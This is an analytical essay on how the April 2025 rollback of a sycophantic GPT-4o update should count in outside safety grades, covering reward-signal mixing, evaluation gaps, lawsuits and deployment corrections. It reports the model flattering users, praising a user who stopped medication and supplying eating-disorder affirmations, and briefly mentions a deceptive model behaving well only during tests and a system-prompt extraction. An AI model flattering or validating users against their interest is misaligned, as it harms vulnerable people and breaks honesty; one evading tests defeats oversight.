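# Rolled-back AI model updates as evidence in developer safety grades

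## The GPT-4o rollback and the question it raises for safety grades

In a rollback, a company restores an earlier version of its software because a newer version has gone wrong after reaching users. The best-known rollback of an AI chatbot dates from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model had begun flattering users, sometimes in conversations where flattery could do harm.

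Outside organisations publish grades of how seriously AI developers take safety. A rollback is hard to grade because it shows both that a fault got past the developer's checks and that the developer could notice and undo it. Whether a rollback should lower or raise the grade depends partly on what happened inside the company and partly on what the grade is for.

### How a developer updates a chatbot

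ChatGPT runs on large language models, programs that learn from a vast body of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever a user types. A model looks like one fixed thing to the user, but the developer keeps replacing it with new versions under the same name. An *update* is a newly trained version that replaces a model already in service. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two public accounts of the April case, reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. The practice has continued since GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes, has an entry from May 2026 for a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant that writes in a different style under the same name.

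To train an update, OpenAI starts with a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained to act as an assistant. OpenAI first uses *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people and existing models. It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model responds to prompts, a scoring system rates the responses, and the training algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

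The ratings come from *reward signals*, which are ways of scoring a response with a number. OpenAI says it tries to capture whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. No single signal measures all of that, so OpenAI combines several and gives each a weight. The choice of signals and weights largely determines how the finished model behaves. OpenAI says this choice is difficult and that each signal "has its quirks".

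OpenAI often tests many small changes to the training process separately, then combines them into one updated model. Only the combined model goes through the review before launch. This process matters a good deal to what happened in April.

The review includes *offline evaluations*, which run the candidate on fixed prompts before any user sees it, to measure things like mathematics, coding and general usefulness. In *expert testing*, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Safety evaluations cover mainly direct harms by a malicious user, and they are *launch-blocking*, so a failure stops the release. For models that may be unusually capable, OpenAI adds tests for severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The last step is an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users get the new version and OpenAI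 compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If the results are good, OpenAI releases the update to the remaining users.

### What the April update did

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) includes an article from 26 April that lists OpenAI's promises: changes to when and how the model saves memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and a model that would feel more intuitive and steer conversations more actively towards "productive results". In the same article, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, praises the new version's intelligence and personality but concedes that it "glazes too much", which is slang for flattering people excessively.

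By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night, began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday 28 April, and finished about a day later. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, almost immediately afterwards, and a longer one on 2 May.

The technical term for this fault is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. Researchers define it differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a user's false belief, because that can be measured, but notes that other researchers include emotional validation and undeserved praise. Most of the April complaints were about these broader forms. OpenAI's own description is broader still and says the model also validated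 doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

In mild cases, the flattery was just cloying. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on an outline. ChatGPT complimented her "great instincts" and assured her that the material was "absolutely pivotal". She admits that she enjoyed the praise until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate.

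Other users got worse advice. One pitched a joke business selling excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes ChatGPT's reply: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." A third user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits the example to Bloomberg.

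These are screenshots and anecdotes that people posted because they were startling, and at least some of the users were play-acting to see what the model would do. OpenAI published no count of affected conversations in either post, so nobody outside the company can say how common the bad replies were. The only figure for scale is ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, which limits how many people could have been exposed but is a poor measure of harm. The play-acting weakens the evidence less than it may seem, because the model had only the text to go on, and a person in real distress could have typed the same words.

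In its longer post, OpenAI names mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as safety concerns raised by this kind of conduct. One could still object that an irritating tone is a product defect and doesn't belong in a safety grade. Altman himself called the model "annoying", as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported, while Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told a Reddit audience that a number of people had found the outgoing, emoji-heavy personality creative and inspiring. But the behaviour also broke OpenAI's own rule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Goldman that the Model Spec has a whole section against sycophancy. So one can call the April behaviour a fault without relying on anyone's taste in chatbots.

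### How adding a reward signal can let flattery through

In its first post explaining the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its second, it said the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

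An example with made-up numbers shows how extra information about what users like can make a model worse, even when the signal that guards against flattery is unchanged. Suppose a user submits a poor business plan and the model can give either a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering reply 0.4. The thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9, and another new signal in the update scores them 0.4 and 0.8.

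To get from scores to behaviour, one needs a rule for what training does with them. Shapira and colleagues work with a standard idealised one:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ before reinforcement learning, $r$ is the combined reward, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high reward. If the only possible replies are a flattering one and a candid one, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{\beta \Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the flattering reply's reward minus the candid one's. Suppose the base model flatters 20% of the time and $\beta = 5$.

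| Weights in the reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary signal only | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 70% primary, 30% thumbs | 0.65 | 0.55 | 13% |
| 70% primary, 30% other new signal | 0.68 | 0.52 | 10% |
| 40% primary, 30% thumbs, 30% other new signal | 0.53 | 0.67 | 33% |

The primary signal scores the candid reply twice as high as the flattering one in every row, but its share of the total falls from 100% to 40%, and by the last row the flattering reply has the higher reward. Neither new signal could have reversed the ranking alone at these weights. A team that tested them one at a time would have seen the candid reply still score higher, along with whatever real benefits each signal brought, and could reasonably have approved both.

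In the middle rows, though, either change alone at least triples flattery compared with the first row, which stands for the version already in service. A test built to count flattering replies would have a chance of detecting that increase, but a test of coding or general usefulness probably would not. Harder training also strengthens the effect of the mix of signals, whether good or bad. With $\beta = 20$, flattery rises from 33% to about 80% in the last row and drops to almost zero in the first.

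Shapira and colleagues prove the general version of this. Training on a reward raises sycophancy exactly when, among the base model's own replies to prompts containing a false belief, agreement has a positive average covariance with the weight $e^{\beta r}$, after a scaling factor for each prompt. For light training, it is enough that agreeing replies earn more reward on average than correcting ones. They trace this bias towards agreement to the people whose preferences the reward is learned from. If raters favour agreement, agreeing replies earn more reward, and optimisation amplifies the bias. In their experiments, the bias appeared on a nontrivial fraction of benchmark prompts.

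OpenAI's explanation fits what theory predicts, but that doesn't show it is what happened in April 2025. The company called it an "early assessment" and has published neither its weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. There are also other possible causes. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. (A system message, or system prompt, is the set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's words.) A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the message, and the version Goldman quotes included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

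I suspect several of these contributed, and a grader should care how much each one did. A bad line in a system prompt is a slip that a developer can correct in an evening, but a bad mix of reward signals gets into the trained model, and removing it means training again or going back to an earlier version.

### From the event to the grade

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update was a *rollback* in the strict sense, which means putting the previous version of a model back into service after an update has reached users. In June 2025 OpenAI also rolled back a version of o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. *Reversal* is the broader term for any withdrawal, suspension or undoing of a release. For example, when OpenAI found in February 2026 that it had accidentally shortened the time one of its models spent thinking,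 it restored the old setting, which was a reversal without a change of model. A *postmortem* is a written account of a failure that covers what happened, why, and what will change. Software engineers have long written them after outages, and Willison (2025), a developer who had found OpenAI's first post thin, thought the second resembled a good postmortem.

A *safety grade* is a letter or score that an outside body gives a developer for its safety practice. The best-known letter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven independent experts marked nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026. Anthropic came top with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and three companies failed. SaferAI, a non-profit, gives percentages instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored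 the written safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 34%. According to the paper, such scores help regulators see whether a company's policy meets the law, investors judge their exposure, and businesses that build a model into their own products learn what risks they may be taking on. They also give campaigners material for their demands and put pressure on the companies, which tend to respond to public marks when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators. That pressure depends on people hearing about the grade, and mostly they hear only the letter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July letters to readers who were unlikely to open an evidence file of more than a hundred pages.

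The two kinds of grade treat a rollback differently. SaferAI scores companies' written commitments, so an event like the April 2025 rollback would affect OpenAI's score only if it led the company to rewrite its policy. The Future of Life Institute does look at events. For its 2026 edition it added an indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", which documents publicly reported incidents involving serious potential or actual harm and evaluates how the company handled each one. A single indicator therefore covers both the fault and the response, and each reviewer decides how much it counts because the Institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain.

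The GPT-4o rollback gives a reviewer evidence about two different abilities. *Prevention* is keeping a fault from reaching users, and *correction* is noticing, limiting, reversing and explaining a fault that has reached them. The model OpenAI released, to a service with half a billion weekly users, broke the company's own published rules, and some of its expert testers had felt before the release that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the model within five days of starting the rollout, and within another few days it described the failure publicly at some length. A developer can be good at either ability and poor at the other, but a single overall grade can't show the difference.

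A grader could lower the developer's grade, reasoning that a safety grade should measure how well a developer protects its users and that here the protection failed. Another grader could raise it, reasoning that every developer eventually ships faults and the ones worth trusting find them, undo them and disclose them. A third option is to score prevention and correction separately, so that the incident lowers the developer's prevention score and raises its correction score.

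## The case for lowering the grade

The case for a lower grade starts with ChatGPT's users, who relied on OpenAI to keep harmful behaviour out of the product. For several days in the last week of April 2025, the company failed to do so. The faulty update passed all of OpenAI's checks, although some of its expert testers had felt uneasy about it. The rollback leaves little doubt that the failure was real, because a company does not withdraw the default model of its main product lightly.

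OpenAI then learned how bad the fault was by giving the update to everyone. The state attorneys general (2025) who wrote to OpenAI and twelve other AI companies that December object to this way of finding faults. They say they support innovation, but not "using our residents, especially children, as guinea pigs". A developer can fairly reply that no internal test reproduces the conversations of half a billion people, and that software companies try changes on live users all the time. But a confusing new menu does a user very little harm, while praise for stopping medication could do a great deal, and OpenAI had not asked ChatGPT's users that week whether they wanted to try a new version. According to Georgetown Law, one remedy OpenAI promised afterwards was to let more users test models before release, which answers the objection only if those users volunteer.

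Restoring the old model also doesn't help users who have already acted on the new one's advice. OpenAI can replace a model for all users within about a day, far faster than a carmaker can recall a car, but a carmaker writes to the owners. Georgetown Law asks how OpenAI informed the users who had received such advice. The attorneys general want companies to notify exposed users promptly, clearly and directly. OpenAI's two posts addressed the public, and many of the most affected users may never have read them.

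These critics also expect the fault to return because they trace it to an incentive. Georgetown Law points out that AI companies gain when users enjoy their products, and that making a chatbot agreeable is one way to achieve this. A rollback removes one model but leaves that incentive in place. The attorneys general therefore ask companies to keep revenue out of safety decisions and to judge their leaders on safety outcomes as well as growth.

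The April rollback is poor evidence that the developer would catch subtler flattery. Users mocked the model's flattery, the company was embarrassed, and the model was gone within days, so there are commercial limits to how much a chatbot can flatter. But users complained because the flattery was crude. Georgetown Law reports a warning from AI experts that models may learn to flatter more skilfully, and someone who enjoys praise without recognising it as flattery has no reason to complain.

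### What the critics ask for

None of these critics was writing about a letter grade. Four former senior technologists from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice wrote Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief, partly for law enforcers.

Those who favor a lower grade see the update as part of a longer decline in OpenAI's safety practices. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had worked on how to control future, much more capable AI, and nearly half of the company's researchers on the safety of such systems reportedly left in the following months. In February and April 2025 it launched two products before publishing their safety reports. The Financial Times reported on 10 April that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. On 15 April, nine days before the update began reaching users,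 OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe dangers from its models. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI announced in the new version that it would consider releasing "high risk" models, and it removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before release.

The brief offers no evidence that any of these changes let the April update through, though the timing is suggestive. The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). A flattering chatbot would probably not cause harm on that scale. The changes do support a judgement about OpenAI's priorities, since it gave manipulation less formal attention in the same month that it released a model prone to telling people what they wanted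 to hear.

Georgetown Law ends its brief by asking what OpenAI knew about sycophancy before the release, who approved the update, how it scored on the company's own metrics, what score would have stopped it, and what tests showed that the fix had worked. The answers would be more useful evidence for a grade. By the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

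According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the 42 attorneys general gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. They could back their requests with legal powers. They write that companies may already be breaking state laws on defective products, warnings to users and unfair practices, and they cite OpenAI's postmortem on how sycophancy arises.

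Their list has sixteen items. They want companies to test for sycophantic and delusional output before release, log incidents publicly, and publish the specific changes they make to training and evaluation afterwards. They also ask for "well-documented recall procedures with provable track records of success" for when a company cannot otherwise stem dangerous output. For this, they refer companies to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall checklist for manufacturers.

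If every chatbot company should be able to recall a faulty product, OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 met only a minimum standard, and a grader has little reason to reward it. But a company can hardly build a track record of successful recalls without recalling something. The attorneys general would presumably count a clean rollback in OpenAI's favour when assessing recalls, and count the inadequate testing before release against it as a separate item.

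### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Families and former users have sued OpenAI over deaths and breakdowns that they blame on ChatGPT. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve of the cases in San Francisco. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By June, the proceeding included at least 18 suits, IBTimes UK reported in *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

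The plaintiffs' claims go well beyond the April update. Some allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week in May 2024 to launch GPT-4o a day before Google presented a rival. Others allege that the company deliberately designed the model to make users emotionally dependent on it.

The dates matter when these cases are used as evidence about the rollback, because OpenAI had restored the earlier version of GPT-4o by the end of April 2025, before all three deaths. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him to combine two drugs on 31 May 2025, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. Alice Carrier, 24, died by suicide on 2 July 2025, and her mother alleges that she had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024.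 In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, including a belief that she was trying to kill him.

These deaths are therefore little evidence of what the withdrawn update did during its few days in service. If the allegations are true, the version OpenAI went back to was also dangerous for some people, which is worse for the company. The rollback would then have removed only an exaggerated form of the fault. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the Nelson suit that the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available" and that the company had continued to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, but that does not answer a claim about what the model did while people were using it.

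The courts had not settled these questions by late 2026. In April a federal judge let the Soelberg estate's suit go ahead alongside a state suit by his mother's estate, deciding only that the two cases were different enough to run at the same time (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). Florida sued OpenAI in June. Eight more states announced suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and five of those states' attorneys general had signed the December letter. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced three further suits the same week. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. The growing number of suits does not prove fault,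 because the suits are accusations.

### A mark that fell months after the rollback

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have already marked OpenAI down over harm linked to ChatGPT. The institute's AI Safety Index has six domains, one of which, Current Harms, covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". OpenAI's grade in that domain fell from a B in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) to a C- in December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the winter edition, attributes the lower scores in this domain "in no small part" to recent incidents involving ChatGPT. The reviewers advised OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide and to "act less adversarially toward alleged victims".

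The earlier B is the more surprising grade. The Institute gathered evidence for the summer edition between 24 March and 24 June 2025, a period that includes the rollback, and its reviewers still gave OpenAI the best Current Harms grade of the seven companies. Neither edition had an indicator for incidents under Current Harms. The winter evidence consisted of benchmark scores and information on watermarking, user privacy and whether outsiders could remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. Reviewers who marked OpenAI down for the incidents presumably relied on outside knowledge, which their freedom to weigh the evidence allowed.

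It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the incidents. Between the two editions, the Institute dropped two robustness tests and added a new set of benchmarks. xAI, which had no part in the ChatGPT incidents, also fell in the same domain, from D+ to F. OpenAI's overall grade meanwhile rose from C to C+, because the index averages all six domains and the company improved in others.

### Judging a decision by its outcome

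A defender of OpenAI could object that the critics are judging the decision to release the model by how it turned out. Sound decisions sometimes end badly, and people who know the result tend to judge the decision too harshly (*outcome bias*). If the April test results were good, and the testers were no more uneasy than before other updates that went fine, releasing the model may have been reasonable.

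The critics can point to a gap in OpenAI's testing that existed regardless of what users later reported. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and had discussed the risk internally, but it had no evaluation for sycophancy before release.

A grade is partly an estimate of how well the developer will protect users next time, so outcomes are legitimate evidence for it. An insurer learns something from a driver's record of crashes even if each crash, taken alone, looks like bad luck. Blame is different, because whether the person who approved the update deserves it should depend only on what that person could have known.

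The objection does succeed against one use of the evidence. OpenAI's decision to release the April update was no worse in December 2025 than it had been in July, when the reviewers gave the company a B. A grader who judges that decision more harshly because people died after later conversations with other versions of the model makes the mistake the defender describes. If the allegations hold up, those deaths count against how OpenAI ran GPT-4o over a much longer period.

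### Every developer ships some faults

One could also argue that a single bad update tells a grader nothing, since every developer ships one eventually. An example with made-up numbers shows how much it should tell. Suppose careful developers ship a harmful update one time in twenty and careless ones one time in five, and a grader thinks a particular developer is equally likely to be either. The grader then learns that exactly one of its last five updates was harmful. The probability of that is

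$$5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.20$$

for a careful developer and

$$5 \times 0.20 \times 0.80^4 \approx 0.41$$

for a careless one. The evidence favours carelessness by about two to one, so the grader's belief that the developer is careless should rise from 50% to about 67%. That justifies a somewhat lower mark. The four harmless updates soften the blow, since the harmful one alone would have raised the figure to 80%.

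OpenAI's record looks roughly like this, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year and one rollback. But the real rates could be quite different from the invented ones. Without knowing how many updates other developers shipped and how many went wrong, a grader can't tell whether one in five is worse than usual. A grader also risks penalising only the developers that admit their faults. That risk was small in April 2025, because users had exposed the flattery before OpenAI withdrew the model.

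The Future of Life Institute asks its reviewers to grade companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. In the winter edition, an A in Current Harms meant no meaningful safety failures, a B allowed rare moderate ones, and a C allowed occasional ones. The reviewers described frequent failures and inadequate control of serious harms as "universal patterns", and no company scored above a C+ in that domain. On such a scale, faults lower a developer's grade even if every other developer ships them too. A quick rollback can help the grade only by showing that the company kept serious harms under control.

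## The case for raising the grade

A defender of OpenAI can accept that the April update should never have reached users and still argue that the episode counts in the company's favour. OpenAI made parts of this argument in its longer postmortem and later in its answer to a Future of Life Institute survey. Outside commentators praised the company's speed or openness but were not discussing its safety grade.

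### Faults that appear only in wide use

OpenAI wrote in the postmortem that its "evals won't catch everything". It has extensive tests for the severe dangers it knows about, but relies partly on real-world use to reveal subtler problems, such as a change in tone.

Some of this is simple arithmetic. If a fault appears in a fraction $p$ of conversations, the probability that $n$ test conversations all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, a developer needs roughly

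$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

test conversations. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 tests to find, and somebody would have to recognise it when it came up. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the same fault would appear 5,000 times in the first week.

The April flattery was probably much more common than that, since users were complaining within two days. If it affected even one conversation in twenty, a set of about sixty test conversations would probably have included an example. OpenAI lacked a test that counted flattery, and running more conversations would not have fixed that.

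Wide use can also reveal problems that short tests would miss, however many were run. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, note that some harms take time to develop, while others arise only when a model interacts with other systems or with people who misuse it in unexpected ways. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it was over. They also warn about incremental updates that a developer releases without reassessing the risks.

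The point about time applies best to April. OpenAI says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A test of single replies can't show someone coming to depend on a chatbot over several weeks. OpenAI has since added tests that come closer. In its 2026 survey answers, it describes evaluations for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. OpenAI now routinely runs these evaluations before launches.

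The model's failure in use seems to have pushed OpenAI to better prevent a danger it already knew about. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy before April 2025 and had research under way on emotional reliance, but it had not made that research part of its launch process. Acting on a known danger deserves some credit, though less than discovering a new one.

### The ability to withdraw a model

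O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, based their approach on how cybersecurity teams handle break-ins. They use *deployment corrections* to mean the restrictions a developer can impose on a model already in service. The mildest affect only particular users, for example by blocking people who misuse the model. A developer can also limit how often people use the model, remove features, filter its output, or forbid certain uses, such as high-stakes ones. The most drastic correction is a shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

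OpenAI made two corrections in April. On a Sunday night it changed the system prompt to alter the model's behaviour while keeping the model in service, and it then withdrew the faulty version by rolling back the update. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may also need to withdraw earlier versions when it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem. The lawsuits over GPT-4o raise the question of whether restoring the earlier version was enough.

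The framework has four stages:

- In *preparation*, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who has authority, and arranges fallbacks for customers who depend on the model.
- In *monitoring*, it collects data on the model's behaviour and passes worrying cases to the people who can act.
- In *execution*, it applies the correction and tells customers and the relevant authorities.
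- In *recovery and follow-up*, it repairs the model, restores service, investigates the cause and changes its procedures.

OpenAI's account of April covers the last three stages reasonably well, starting with two days of watching early use and user feedback. It is harder to tell how much the company had prepared. A company with agreed thresholds and a rehearsed plan could produce the same public timeline as one whose staff improvised over a weekend, but only the first would be likely to do as well next time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on this framework, treats thresholds and continuous monitoring as necessary to support any correction.

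A response can still count in a company's favour if the company learned of the fault from the public. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company learns from journalists that people are using its model in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company then limits how many prompts customers can send, while exempting emergency services and other critical users. The important facts in that example are that somebody at the company was following the news and had a procedure ready.

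A rollback procedure that works for a flattering model could also withdraw one that had begun helping people build weapons. O'Brien and colleagues designed their framework for such catastrophes. They also worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more people and businesses depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people depended on either. OpenAI's rollback is somewhat reassuring because it withdrew the default model of a service with half a billion weekly users, although it had an older version ready and never had to take ChatGPT offline.

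A 24-hour rollback that begins four days after release may be fast enough for a flattering chatbot, but it would be slow for a model helping someone attack a computer network. O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that automated systems can fail rapidly. They also accept the usual priority in engineering safety of designing out hazards before planning how to respond to accidents.

### OpenAI's survey answer

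OpenAI has asked for credit for the rollback in a survey that directly affects its grade. For the 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which emergency measures they had in place. One option was the ability to restore a previous version of a model worldwide within 12 hours. To choose it, a company also needed to have successfully tested a full rollback in the past 12 months, including on models in internal use.

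OpenAI didn't tick that option. It chose "Other" and wrote that it can roll back models quickly around the world, citing GPT-4o as a case where the mechanism was "successfully utilized". It did not explain the choice, but the April rollback would not have met the Institute's standard, because it took about twice the permitted time and was 13 months old when the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

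Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked the 12-hour rollback and every other emergency measure on the list, including a live drill. The report's summary credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", though its overall grade was a D-. OpenAI's highlights do not include the rollback, perhaps because they cover recent progress.

OpenAI's evidence is better in one respect, because anyone could watch the model change in April 2025, whereas Z.ai only described its own tests. A real withdrawal also involves angry users and commercial losses, which a drill leaves out. Even so, one successful rollback shows that OpenAI could roll back a model that week. It is weak evidence of whether the company could now do it in half the time, which is what the Institute asked.

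### Models that nobody can call back

Only a developer that controls access to its model can roll it back for everyone. OpenAI runs the model behind ChatGPT, so it can replace that model without users having to do anything. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download and run. These developers can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but they can't delete the copies people have already downloaded or force anyone to switch.

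O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because a developer could hardly enforce the restrictions. They urge companies to keep control of access and to be careful about partners who hold the weights. Paul Roetzer, founder of the Marketing AI Institute, drew the same lesson from April, saying that with an open-source model "you can't roll these things back".

Supporters of a higher grade can count OpenAI's control over GPT-4o, which let it remove the faulty update, as a safeguard that developers of open models lack. Those developers can reply that the same control let OpenAI send the update to every user in two days, whereas people who run a downloaded model keep the old version until they choose to replace it.

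Testing before release matters more when a developer can't withdraw a model. OpenAI's survey answers show that it tested its open model, gpt-oss, differently from its closed model GPT-5.5. For gpt-oss, whose weights it published, the company trained versions to excel at dangerous biological and cyber tasks in order to estimate the worst case. It did no such training for GPT-5.5. Because it does not release that model's weights, OpenAI thought it was enough to test versions trained to be helpful without the usual training against harm. Presumably the main reason for the difference is that anyone with the weights can retrain a model for harmful purposes, but being unable to recall the model is another reason to test it more severely. A grader who gives a developer credit for being able to withdraw a closed model should consider that the developer may also have tested it less severely.

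### What an admission costs

Admitting a fault can hurt a company, so an admission gives outsiders evidence about the company that makes it. O'Brien and colleagues list reputational, financial and legal harm among the reasons a developer might avoid correcting a model, and a competitor that keeps a faulty model running may gain customers. OpenAI's candour had at least one unwelcome result, as the attorneys general cited its postmortem in their warning letter seven months later.

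Carmakers respond to similar costs. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes University of Notre Dame research on the timing of recalls. One company's recall tends to prompt a cluster of recalls by its competitors, because a company that announces later avoids being the first in the news for a safety problem. The resulting delays are unnecessary but may not be conscious. A voluntary admission can therefore be sincere even if its timing suits the company.

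In the made-up example from the case for lowering the grade, one harmful update in five raised a grader's belief that the developer was careless from 50% to 67%. A frank admission could more than reverse that increase. Suppose careful developers publish a frank account of such a failure 60% of the time and careless ones only 20% of the time. Because a careful developer is three times as likely to publish one, the grader's belief that the developer is careless falls from 67% to 40%, which is lower than before the faulty update.

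If careless developers were frank 50% of the time, the same account would lower the probability that the developer is careless only to about 63%. For the response to outweigh the fault in this example, a careful developer must be more than twice as likely as a careless one to respond this way. Much of the disagreement about the grade is over whether this is true of OpenAI's response.

The rollback alone probably doesn't justify raising OpenAI's grade. Users were already mocking ChatGPT all over the internet, and a careless company would also have wanted the embarrassment to end. OpenAI's second postmortem is better evidence for a higher grade. In it, the company disclosed that some of its expert testers had felt something was off and that it had released the model anyway, which it called "the wrong call". Outsiders had no obvious way to discover this, and a company concerned only with its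 image could have left it out.

Commentators mostly praised this openness. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* credited the company for its transparency, which the Marketing AI Institute called unusual. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), AI researcher Nathan Lambert described the rollback as quick and the backlash as reasonable. Willison was "delighted" by the second postmortem as an explanation, but he thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers.

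OpenAI's first explanation was less well received. Willison found it notable mainly because OpenAI had posted about the problem on its news site at all, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, called the explanation "paper thin" in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. The frank account came three days after the first, so criticism may have helped prompt it. That would make it weaker evidence of OpenAI's own habits, though many companies facing the same criticism would have said nothing more.

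### Developers that never reverse anything

A developer with no rollbacks may have shipped no serious faults, or it may have shipped several and missed them. The number of faults it reverses depends on how many it ships, what share it notices and how willing it is to act. Suppose one developer ships ten faults and reverses six, while another ships twenty and reverses two. The first has three times as many rollbacks, but it leaves only four faults in service, compared with eighteen for the second.

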